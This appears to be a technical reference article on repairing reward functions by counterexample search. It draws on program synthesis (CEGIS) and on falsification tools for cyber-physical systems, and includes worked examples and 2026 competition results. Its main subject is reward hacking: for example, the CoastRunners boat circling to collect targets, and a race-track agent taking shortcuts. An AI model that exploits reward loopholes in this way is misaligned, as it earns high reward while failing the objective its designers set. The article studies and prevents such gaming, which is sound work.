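# Counterexample-guided repair of reward specifications in reinforcement learning

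## Reward loopholes, program synthesis from counterexamples, and falsification

Counterexample-guided repair of reward specifications corrects the rule that scores a learning system's behaviour. A search looks for behaviour that scores highly without doing what the designer wanted. The designer or a program then changes the rule so that this behaviour no longer scores highly, and the search runs again on the new rule. The problem of faulty rules comes from reinforcement learning, the alternation of search and repair comes from program synthesis, and many of the search methods come from engineers who test control systems in simulation.

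### Reinforcement learning and the proxy reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step, the environment is in some state (for a boat, its position and speed, plus everything else that affects what happens next). The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a *reward function* gives the agent a number. In some tasks, the agent receives this number only once, at the end of the attempt. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

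"More" needs a definition, since rewards arrive at different times. The usual one is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, while γ (the discount factor) is a number slightly below 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. So an agent that can collect a reward of 1 per step indefinitely should choose a single reward that ends the game only if that reward is more than 100.

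The designer of a reward function has an *intended objective*, which may or may not be written down. The reward function is a *proxy reward* that stands in for this objective, and training uses only the proxy. A *loophole* is a way to score highly on the proxy reward while failing the intended objective.

The standard example of a reward loophole comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would still reflect the race and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same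 three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way round the track and did not finish the race.

It is tempting to call this a failure of learning, but the learning worked. As DeepMind (2020) points out in its account of the same boat, the reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy itself: going in circles was the best thing to do under the reward the agent actually had. A stronger learning algorithm would presumably have found the lagoon sooner. The fault lay in the reward function, and that is where a repair has to go. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, which is roughly the hope behind the whole method: show the training process one bad case and the bad case goes away. (Whether another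 one takes its place is a separate matter.)

In theory, such cases are not unusual. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper, calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true one. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless for training. The theorem guarantees that some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other, but not that training will make that change. For a finite set of policies, the same paper proves that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. So even without a proxy that agrees with the objective everywhere, a designer can still hope to close the loopholes that training would reach.

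Closing a loophole requires a usable description of it. An *environment configuration* is one setting of everything that can vary in the task, including the layout, starting state, disturbances and files. A *counterexample* to a reward function pairs an environment configuration with a behaviour in it that shows a loophole. In CoastRunners, the configuration is the course with its reappearing targets, and the behaviour is the circling.

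### Program synthesis from counterexamples

Programmers met a similar problem earlier, in a setting where everything is exact. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), wanted to help people who know the general shape of a fast program but would rather not work out its constants and lookup tables. The programmer writes a *sketch*, which is a program with holes in it, and separately a slow, plainly correct version of the same function. The computer has to fill the holes so that the two versions agree on every input. In symbols:

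there exists c such that, for all x, P(x) = S(x, c)

where P is the slow version, S is the sketch, c is the set of values for the holes and x is the input. More generally, the task is to find a program p such that some property holds for every input x. The difficulty is that a single p has to serve all inputs at once, and trying every p on every x is hopeless when both come in astronomical numbers.

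The way round it is a loop between two programs, a synthesizer and a checker:

1. Pick one input at random and start a list with it.
2. The synthesizer looks for a candidate that is correct on every input in the list. If there is none, stop: the sketch has no solution.
3. The checker looks for any input, listed or not, on which the candidate is wrong. If there is none, stop: the candidate is the answer.
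4. Otherwise add the failing input to the list and go back to step 2.

The synthesizer considers only a short list of inputs at a time, and the checker only one program. In the original system both were SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula over true-or-false variables has a solution. The 2006 paper called its algorithm "counterexample-driven". *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) uses the now-standard name, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), for a more general version.

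A toy case is small enough to run by hand. Find whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and 12, such that for every whole number x from 0 to 7

x² ≤ ax + b ≤ x² + 12.

At these points, a straight line must never be below the curve x² or more than 12 above it. There are 169 pairs to choose from. Suppose the synthesizer always takes the smallest a that works on the listed inputs, then the smallest b, while the checker tries the inputs from 7 down to 0 and returns the first failure. Suppose also that the starting input is 0.

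| Inputs in the list | Candidate | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a = 0, b = 0 | Fails at x = 7: the value is 0, the permitted range 49 to 61 |
| 0, 7 | a = 6, b = 7 | Fails at x = 4: the value is 31, the permitted range 16 to 28 |
| 0, 7, 4 | a = 7, b = 0 | Correct on all eight inputs |

The counterexample x = 7 requires 7a + b to be at least 49. Since b is at most 12, this rules out every a up to 5, and the next candidate is 6x + 7. The counterexample x = 4 requires 4a + b to be at most 28. With a = 6, b would have to be both at least 7 and at most 4. This rules out a = 6 and leaves 7x, so the search needed to try only three of the 169 candidates.

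If the checker instead counts upwards from 0, the candidates are 0, 1, 4, 9, x + 12, 3x + 10, 5x + 6 and 7x, with the inputs 1 to 7 as counterexamples in turn. The answer is the same, but all eight inputs are in the list before the loop reaches it, so the choice of counterexample considerably affects how many inputs the loop needs. If the permitted margin is 11 instead of 12, no pair works. The inputs 0, 7 and 4 are enough to show this, and the loop stops at step 2 without a solution.

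The upward run is also the worst case. No input can enter the list twice, so with finitely many inputs the loop must end, as Solar-Lezama and colleagues argue. (With infinitely many candidates this guarantee can disappear, as Jha and Seshia (2015) explain in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*.) But a bound of 2¹²⁸ rounds is too large to be useful. In practice, CEGIS relies on an empirical hypothesis, stated by Solar-Lezama (2012) in *Program sketching*, that for most sketches a small set of inputs covers all the corner cases, and a candidate that handles those inputs correctly will handle all inputs correctly. His example is a routine that removes an element from a linked list. There are very many possible lists, but only a few cases cause trouble: removing the first element, the last, or the only one.

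For some hard problems, the loop has needed only a small fraction of the possible inputs. For one round of the AES cipher, which takes a 128-bit block as input, the system had to fill in tables with 32,768 unknown bits. It needed 655 rounds of the loop and a little over an hour. Across the 2006 benchmarks, the number of rounds rose with the number of unknown bits and did not track the number of possible inputs. But when Solar-Lezama had the system learn the addition of two 4-bit numbers as a bare lookup table, the loop went through every possible input, because each input gives information about only one entry in the table.

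In the AES case, checking took about 66 minutes and synthesis about 13, with the last ten checks averaging 50 seconds each. Checking took this long even though the program was finite and the solver had access to all of its code.

### Falsification

Cars, aircraft and policies computed by large neural networks are harder to check. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) covers the testing of systems in which software and physical machinery interact. According to the survey, formal verification can prove that such a system has no failures, but it needs a mathematical model of the system's internals and often has trouble with large problems. The alternative is *falsification*, which means treating the system as a black box and simulating it many times to look for an input or disturbance that makes it violate a stated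 requirement.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) explains falsification with a simulated car that has an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest, and its speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. An input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, which narrowly meets the requirement. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which is a counterexample. A run's *robustness value* is its distance from the limit, here 0.4 below it in the first run and 0.2 above it in the second. A search can use this value to identify promising inputs.

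The standard tools for this work are S-TaLiRo and Breach, both add-ons to the engineering software Matlab. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) describes a cycle in which a sampler generates an input, a simulator runs it, and an analyser computes a robustness value that guides the choice of the next input. In a demonstration on a heating system with ten rooms and four heaters, the tool found starting temperatures and an input signal that let a room get colder than its limit. Verimag's *Breach* also runs simulations, monitors formal requirements and searches for violations. It has users in universities and the car industry, according to *BreachFlows* (Donzé, 2020).

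When S-TaLiRo runs out of time without finding a violation, it returns the run that came closest to one. It does not return a certificate of safety, because a violation may still exist. For example, the speed limit of 120 can be violated essentially by flooring the accelerator, but some tools miss this. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) collects results from an annual competition between falsification tools, in which each tool had ten attempts at this requirement, typically with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Random search never found a violation. Neither did ATheNA, a tool that uses S-TaLiRo, although its users had added a hint by hand that favoured high throttle and low braking. ForeSee, which uses Breach, found a violation in eight of its ten attempts, after 473 simulations on average.

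*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) distinguishes precisely between complete searchers and falsifiers. A *complete searcher* is certain to find a counterexample whenever one exists. The checker in the toy case above is complete because it tries all eight inputs, and a SAT solver working on a finite program is also complete. A *falsifier* can find real counterexamples but cannot show that there are none. Counterexamples from either are equally good, so the difference matters mainly when a search finds nothing. An empty result from a complete searcher proves that no counterexample exists. An empty result from a falsifier justifies somewhat more confidence, and how much more depends on how hard and how widely it searched.

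CEGIS will run with either. Solar-Lezama considers it an advantage that the loop can use a fast but incomplete checker, such as automatic test generation. But step 3 then means "stop if the search has not found a counterexample" rather than "stop if there is no counterexample", so the final answer is no longer guaranteed.

The word *verifier* has two meanings in this literature. In formal methods it means a complete searcher, which is how Boetius and colleagues define it. In work on training language models, it usually means the program that awards the reward, such as a test suite that an agent's code has to pass. Such a program may run only a dozen tests, which prove nothing about the remaining inputs, and the program itself can need repair. From here on, *grader* means the program that awards reward to finished work, and *complete searcher* means a search that always finds a counterexample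 if one exists.

When a reward function replaces the program in the CEGIS loop and a falsifier replaces the complete searcher, three questions become pressing. Does the loop stop, or can repairs and new counterexamples alternate forever? When a search finds no counterexample, how much of the space of environment configurations has it covered? How often does a repaired reward fail again in a new search that played no part in the repair?

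## How the synthesis loop changes when the candidate is a reward function

A synthesized program has to be correct on every input. When the candidate is a reward function, the inputs become environment configurations, and whether the candidate is correct depends on what an agent would learn from it. The task is to find a reward function r such that

for every configuration e, and every policy π that is near-optimal for r in e, π meets the intended objective in e.

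A policy π is *near-optimal* in e if its expected return is less than ε below the highest expected return that any policy can get in e, where ε is a small positive number. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so a reward function is not much use if it gives the wrong behaviour only slightly less return than the right one.

The same condition is easier to check as a margin. For each configuration, take the highest return among policies that meet the objective and subtract the highest return among policies that fail it. The reward solves the problem if this margin is at least ε in every configuration. A counterexample is a configuration where the margin is smaller, together with the failing policy that has the highest return. The condition also excludes the trivial repair of setting every reward to zero, because every policy then has the same return and the margin is zero.

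Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study this problem for a single configuration in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*. Their designer starts from an existing reward and looks for the smallest change that makes every near-optimal policy take only admissible actions. They prove that even finding a change close to the smallest is NP-hard, so a fast general method probably does not exist. The problem is hard because the number of admissible policies can be exponentially large. If actions don't affect which state comes next, the designer can treat each state separately, and the problem becomes easy.

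Finding a suitable reward can be much easier if the change can be of any size. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a list of acceptable policies and a finite set of configurations with the same states and actions. It either finds one reward that suits every configuration or reports that none exists. They also prove that there may be no such reward even when each configuration has a suitable one. Their requirement is stricter than the one above, because every acceptable policy must earn more reward than every unacceptable one. The requirement above is only that the near-optimal policies be acceptable, so the impossibility result does not carry over directly. However, a designer who considers only a limited family of rewards can still find that none of them works.

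### The loop

Designers already work in something like a loop, as He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe. An engineer writes a reward that works in a few chosen environments, eventually meets another where it leads to bad behaviour, adds that one to the set and writes the reward again. In the terms of this reference, the full loop is:

```
given: a first reward r, a search method with a budget, an oracle
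K := some known good behaviours            (the regression set)

repeat
    train a policy on r
    search for configurations and behaviours that score highly on r
    ask the oracle which of these behaviours fail the objective
    if none fail: return r
    add the failures, with their configurations, to K
    repeat
        change r
        for each configuration in K:
            train a new policy on the changed r
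            check that this policy meets the objective
            check that known good behaviour outscores known bad
    until every check passes
        (if no change is left to try: stop without a solution)
```

The search may run the trained policy in many configurations and observe its behavior, or it may target failures more deliberately. If the search is a falsifier, the returned r comes without a guarantee.

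### A race track, worked in full

A small version of the CoastRunners problem illustrates the loop. A car drives along a track of L steps, and the designer wants it to drive the whole track. The car earns a reward of 1 each time it passes a checkpoint, at step L/3 or 2L/3, and 10 when it crosses the finish, which ends the run. The discount factor is 0.99. Each of the nine configurations sets L to a different multiple of 3, from 6 to 30.

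The car can also circle a checkpoint, passing it again every 4 steps, or take a shortcut from the start that reaches the finish in 2 steps and misses both checkpoints. It cannot return to the start once it has left.

At L = 12, driving the whole track returns

0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 10 × 0.99¹² ≈ 0.961 + 0.923 + 8.864 ≈ 10.75.

Circling the first checkpoint forever returns

0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + … = 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 24.4.

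So the car circles, and L = 12 with the circling goes into the regression set as the first counterexample. (Any other length would have served. Circling the first checkpoint returns at least 22.95 at all nine lengths, and the whole track never more than 11.36.)

**Repair 1** pays for each checkpoint only once. At L = 12 the car can now get at most 1.88 without finishing. The short cut returns 10 × 0.99² = 9.801, which is less than 10.75, so the best policy drives the whole track and the stored counterexample passes its retest. A new search over all nine lengths gives a different picture:

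| L | Whole track | Short cut | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.355 | 9.801 | 1.554 |
| 9 | 11.047 | 9.801 | 1.246 |
| 12 | 10.747 | 9.801 | 0.946 |
| 15 | 10.456 | 9.801 | 0.655 |
| 18 | 10.173 | 9.801 | 0.372 |
| 21 | 9.898 | 9.801 | 0.097 |
| 24 | 9.631 | 9.801 | −0.170 |
| 27 | 9.371 | 9.801 | −0.430 |
| 30 | 9.119 | 9.801 | −0.682 |

The short cut has the higher return at three of the nine lengths (24, 27 and 30). At L = 21 its return is lower by less than 0.1, so this length is a fourth counterexample when ε = 0.1. An agent that stops training slightly too early could easily end up on the short cut there.

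The short cut already had a return of 9.801 under the original reward, but circling returned more than twice as much, so a well-trained agent had no reason to take the short cut. Once Repair 1 removed the gain from circling, the short cut became the most rewarding loophole.

**Repair 2** also makes the finish give a reward only if the car has passed both checkpoints. The shortcut now returns 0. The best remaining way to fail is to collect both checkpoints and never finish, which loses the whole finishing reward and lowers the return by 9.41 at L = 6 and 7.40 at L = 30. The margin is large at every length, so the loop can stop. Because there are only nine configurations and a handful of sensible policies, the search is complete and its result is a proof.

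Both repairs need memory because the reward depends on what the car did earlier. Standard learning algorithms and the theorems of Abel and colleagues both assume a reward that depends only on the current step, so the designer has to add a yes-or-no entry to the state for each of the two checkpoints.

The designer could not have avoided this by adjusting the numbers. Suppose the reward is still 10 for finishing and c for each pass of a checkpoint, with no memory of earlier passes. At L = 12, circling stops being worthwhile only if c is below about 0.39, but completing the whole track scores higher than taking the short cut only if c is above about 0.50. No value of c satisfies both conditions, and multiplying both rewards by the same factor changes nothing. The loop therefore stops without a solution, and the designer has to allow a richer kind of reward.

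A weaker repair can also appear to work. If each checkpoint gives a reward of 1.4 only once, the whole track has a higher return than the short cut at all nine lengths in the configurations, though by only 0.007 at L = 30. At L = 33, which is not in the configurations, the short cut has the higher return, 9.80 to 9.55. Repair 2 handles this case correctly because it makes the short cut worthless at any length.

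### Testing a reward means training on it

On the race track, arithmetic was enough to find the best policy. For most tasks, the only general way to find out what behavior a reward produces is to train a policy on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) follows one round of Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the reward code, on a simulated robot that has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, which all passed the preliminary checks, and each then needed a training run of a million steps. The best resulting policy succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst never succeeded. He and Dragan had their simulated car plan its route directly from each candidate reward, and they say that simply putting reinforcement learning inside their loop would be intractable.

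The result of this test also depends on the learner. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied a small grid world where the agent must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. They considered 5,196 reward functions and varied the discount factor, the learning rate and the learning algorithm. Some rewards did well with one setup and badly with another, and the rankings from different setups were largely uncorrelated. They also asked 30 practitioners to design a reward for this world, and 68 percent fitted it too closely to their own algorithm or settings.

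The race track example has the same weakness. With a discount factor of 0.999 and repair 1, driving the whole track returns 11.67 at L = 30, while taking the short cut returns 9.98. The search would have found no counterexample at any of the nine lengths, and the designer would have stopped one repair too early. Later training on this reward with a discount factor of 0.99 would bring the short cut back. A claim that a reward is repaired should therefore specify the discount factor and preferably the learner.

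Some faults do show up before training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes CARD, a method that keeps behaviours from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward ranks the successes above the failures. *CriticHack* (2026) applies a related check to learned rewards that score a robot from camera images. Most failures of the untrained robot made little progress and scored low, but reaching for the wrong object looked like progress and scored above the attempts it competed with. This difference in scores was enough to predict where training would make the behaviour more frequent.

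Such checks can reject a reward with little computation, but passing them is weak evidence that the reward is correct, because they cover only behaviour already seen. Suppose the first search on the race track had returned circling at L = 30 rather than at L = 12. Under repair 1, the return of that stored behaviour drops from 22.95 to 0.90, so the loophole appears closed, but a policy trained at L = 30 would take the short cut. The regression set therefore has to store the configuration as well as the behaviour, and each repair requires training a new policy in that configuration, whereas retesting a stored input in program synthesis requires only one run of the new candidate.

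The judgements, however, stay valid when the reward changes, because circling is a bad way to race under any reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) therefore reuse them in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In each round, their method trains a new policy on the current reward and collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. It then fits the next correction to all the preferences from this and earlier rounds.

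### When nobody has written the objective down

With a sketch, anyone can check a candidate's output by running the slow, correct program. Jha and Seshia regard an explicit specification as one of the main differences between formal synthesis and ordinary machine learning, and their theory assumes that the oracle always answers correctly. Reward designers can rarely assume that they have an explicit specification or an oracle that is always correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the true objective as unobservable, so they have to ask for preferences.

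Partial specifications help, but they miss some bad behavior. To compare the rewards 14 robotics experts designed for a simulated car, He and Dragan wrote seven explicit checks for problems such as collisions, stopping and leaving the track. Some of the cases the experts rated worst passed all seven, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision.

If the oracle misses a failure, the loop may stop early. If it labels a good behaviour as a failure, the mistake goes into the regression set and constrains every later repair. Enough mistakes of this second kind could leave no reward that the loop can accept.

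### Loophole or training failure

When a trained agent clearly fails the objective, the cause may be a faulty reward, weak training, or a bug in the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists all three among the common causes of failed projects. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers language model training, puts almost none of the blame on the learning algorithm and calls the reward the most under-suspected cause. Its warning sign for a faulty reward is that the training reward rises while measured performance on the actual task falls.

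The basic test uses the return. High reward with a failed objective is a loophole, and low reward with a failed objective is a training failure. "High" has to mean close to the best achievable return, as four possible runs on the race track at L = 12 show:

| Reward | What the car does | Return | Best possible | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Circles a checkpoint | 24.4 | 24.4 | Loophole |
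| Original | Stalls before the first checkpoint | 0 | 24.4 | Training failure |
| Original | Drives the whole track | 10.75 | 24.4 | Training failure that hides a loophole |
| Repair 2 | Drives the whole track | 10.75 | 10.75 | No fault |

The case in the third row is probably the most dangerous, because the car does exactly what the designer wanted. A weak learner can make a bad reward look good until someone trains for longer. In Booth and colleagues' study, 53 percent of the practitioners wrote a reward whose optimal policy departed significantly from what they intended, even in that small grid world.

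A suboptimal policy can also be mistaken for reward hacking. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in a grid world with pits, where a one-line edit gives the agent a positive reward for falling into a pit. With a reward of 20, going straight to the nearest pit is the optimal policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. With a reward of 5, the agent also went for the pit, although this is optimal only if the reward exceeds 7.774. The behaviour looked the same in both cases, and the second was at first taken for reward hacking too. The mistake could be corrected because the world was small enough to compute the optimal policy exactly.

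In larger tasks the best achievable return is unknown, so the designer has to compare the bad behaviour with a good one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) suggests estimating the return of the bad run and of the same run changed as little as possible to remove the fault. If the bad run gets the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole, however well the agent was trained. If it gets the lower return, training is the first thing to check, but the reward may still be flawed because some other bad behaviour could get a higher return than the good one.

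This comparison needs no training. Knox and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to nine published rewards for self-driving cars, and seven of them gave a higher return for crashing halfway to the destination than for staying parked. This is plainly a flaw, but whether it is a counterexample in the sense used here depends on the configuration. On a clear road, arriving safely may well give a higher return than either, and the optimal policy may be fine. In a storm where every trip ends in a crash, staying parked is the only acceptable behaviour, but the seven rewards would give a higher return for setting off.

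Behaviour written by hand can serve the same purpose. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies trained on simulated humanoid robots got more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies, one hopping backwards and the other rocking in place, reached comparable scores with no learning involved, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the learning algorithm.

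Exploiting a simulator bug meets the basic test for a reward loophole, because the agent gets a high return while failing the objective. To tell a bug from a loophole, the designer can replay the same behaviour in a corrected or independent simulator. If the return falls sharply, the simulator needs repair. Changing the reward instead would penalise one use of the bug but leave the bug in place for later policies to exploit.

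### Repairing the policy instead

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) describes a similarly named method that changes the policy and leaves the reward alone. The method starts from a trained policy and a written set of safe states. A counterexample is an initial state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. The loop collects these initial states, changes the policy until it stays safe when started from any of them, while keeping its return as high as possible, and then searches for more.

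Removing the counterexamples is the hard part. To find out whether a changed policy is safe from a stored state, the method would have to simulate the whole run. The usual gradient-based training also works badly, because the policy acts many times in a row and the gradients can become enormous. Boetius and Leue therefore train a second model, a *safety critic*, which takes a state and predicts the lowest safety value that the rest of the run will reach. A negative value means that the run will become unsafe. The method then alternates between two steps:

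1. Adjust the critic until it gives a negative value to every stored state from which the current policy is in fact unsafe.
2. Adjust the policy until the critic's value for every stored state is zero or more.

The critic can be wrong about the new policy, so the steps repeat until real runs from all the stored states are safe. If the critic is updated without considering the original policy's unsafe runs, the policy may return to its original form, and the process starts over. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this, but they leave experiments to future work.

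*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) also uses the policy as the candidate. Reinforcement learning produces a controller, and a checker searches for initial conditions from which the controller violates the specification. When the controller passes the check, the loop ends with a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

Repairing a policy has the practical advantage that one can test a candidate by running it, without any new training. But the repair fixes only that policy. On the race track with the original reward, such a repair could make the car drive the whole course at L = 12, even though circling still earns a return of 24.4 and driving only 10.75. Anyone who later trained a new car on the same reward, or kept training the repaired one without the safety constraint, would see the circling return. Repairing the policy may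 well take less effort for a single controller with a clear written requirement, but if many agents will train on the reward, the reward itself needs to be repaired.

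## Searching for environments where the reward is exploited

On the race track, nine lengths were few enough to check one by one. A simulated car or robot has far too many configurations for that, so a search needs a way to tell which of two harmless runs came closer to a failure. Falsification tools calculate this from a formula, but they look for violated requirements. A reward loophole also needs a high reward, so the search has to change before the repair loop can use it.

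### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time. Its simplest formulas compare a quantity with a limit, for example d ≥ 2 for a distance d in metres. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine formulas in the usual way. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", and either can carry a time interval. The requirement on the car with the automatic transmission is

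□[0,20] (speed ≤ 120),

or in words: from 0 to 20 seconds, the speed is always at most 120. Corso and colleagues give two more examples:

◇[0,100] (distance to goal < 10)

□ ¬(horizontal separation < 500 ∧ vertical separation < 100)

The "eventually" formula requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. The other formula requires that two aircraft never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

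A run either satisfies a formula or does not. The robustness value adds by how much, and a few rules are enough to calculate it:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| d ≥ 2 | d − 2 |
| ¬A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
| A ∧ B | the smaller of the two values |
| A ∨ B | the larger of the two values |
| □A | the smallest value of A over the time interval |
| ◇A | the largest value of A over the time interval |

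Suppose a delivery robot must always keep 2 metres away from a customer, but must at some point come within 2.5 metres to hand over a parcel. Its distance over five time steps gives these values:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.1 | |
| d − 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | **0.3** | 0.9 | 2.1 | □(d ≥ 2): 0.3 |
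| 2.5 − d | −2.5 | −0.7 | **0.2** | −0.4 | −1.6 | ◇(d ≤ 2.5): 0.2 |

The robot meets both requirements, and their combined value is the smaller of the two values, 0.2. If the customer leans half a metre towards the robot at step 3, the distance drops to 1.8 and the value of □(d ≥ 2) becomes −0.2, so the robot violates that requirement.

Falsification now becomes a minimisation problem:

minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) over all starting states x₀ and input signals u.

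Here φ is the formula, M is the simulator, which turns a starting state x₀ and an input signal u into a run, and ρ is the robustness value of that run. The search can stop as soon as ρ is negative. Since a signal can take infinitely many shapes, the tools describe it by its values at a few points in time, like the car's ten throttle and brake settings, and fill in the rest. When the system under test is a trained policy, x₀ and u are parts of the environment configuration, such as where the robot starts, how the customer moves and how strongly the wind blows.

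The minimisation is hard partly because the simulator is a black box, so the search cannot calculate in which direction the value falls. The rules also discard most of the run. In the example, the result depends only on step 3, so small changes to the other four distances would not affect it.

### How the tools choose the next simulation

Breach and Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, both let the user change the search method. *Simulated annealing* starts from a random input and repeatedly tries a small change to it. It keeps every change that lowers the robustness value, and keeps changes that raise it with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. Early on, this lets the search escape a shallow local minimum, but later it can get stuck in one. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) uses formulas chosen so that 55 to 90 percent of 1,000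 annealing runs in Ψ-TaLiRo found a violation, which means at least one run in ten on each formula missed an existing violation. It counts a run as stuck after 300 iterations without progress.

*Nelder-Mead* keeps a small set of inputs, one more than the number of dimensions (eleven for the ten settings of the car), and keeps moving the worst of them to the far side of the others. It explores only near its starting points, so a poor start usually means a poor result. Breach deals with this by scanning first. In its set-up for the 2021 competition, which Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) describe in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, it tried up to 64 inputs with every setting at an extreme, then spread further samples over the whole space until it had 100, and only then ran Nelder-Mead from the most promising ones. If Breach regularly found a violation within 100 simulations, Nelder-Mead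 had contributed nothing to it. (Ten settings have 1,024 extreme combinations, so 64 of them are far from all.)

*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of inputs from a normal distribution, simulates them and moves the distribution towards the best ones. It also adapts the distribution's shape, so it can learn relationships between inputs, such as more throttle helping only together with less brake. Describing the shape takes 55 numbers in ten dimensions and 5,050 in a hundred, and every batch requires more simulations. The *cross-entropy method* also samples in batches and refits its distribution to the best samples of each. If these all come from one region, the distribution can narrow to that region and miss failures elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) say they tried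 a different approach because of this kind of premature convergence, especially in high-dimensional spaces.

*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to all the results so far. For any untried input, the model supplies a predicted robustness value and an uncertainty. The next simulation goes to the input p with the largest expected improvement,

EI(p) = E[max(0, f* − f(p))],

where f* is the lowest value so far and f(p) is the still unknown value at p. Because it uses every earlier result, the method suits slow simulators. But the model assumes that similar inputs give similar values, and one late gear change can break that assumption. Its calculations also involve a matrix with a row for every past simulation, so they slow down as the search continues.

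All of these methods rely on the robustness value, which can fail to reflect how close a run is to a violation. Another requirement on the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of the values for "not A" and "B". When the engine peaks at 3,400 and the speed at 45, these values are 400 and 5, so the robustness is 400. A run with the same engine peak and a top speed of 49 is closer to a violation, but its robustness is also 400. The car's speed makes no difference until the engine's peak is within a few revolutions of the limit.

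Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, call this the scale problem and point out that measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make it worse. They keep the two numbers separate by searching on one part of the formula at a time. A multi-armed bandit algorithm chooses the part based on how much progress each has brought so far. With this method, changing the units made almost no difference to the results. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Motion Planning*, instead convert everything to time, for example by dividing each distance by the ship's maximum speed.

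### Results from the 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the 2026 ARCH-COMP falsification competition. In one of its two formats, every tool must describe the input signals in the same way, which makes the search methods easier to compare. For this format, the table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets. CRLFal, a newcomer, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that chooses the input step by step, and it stops after 100 simulations instead of the usual 1,500.

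| Requirement | Random search | ATheNA (annealing) | ForeSee (CMA-ES) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian) | CRLFal (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (83) | 7 (52) | 10 (14) | 10 (21) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, 2.5 seconds in that gear | 10 (48) | 10 (119) | 10 (40) | 10 (37) | 10 (23) |
| The engine and car speed requirement above | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) |
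| Speed at most 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) |
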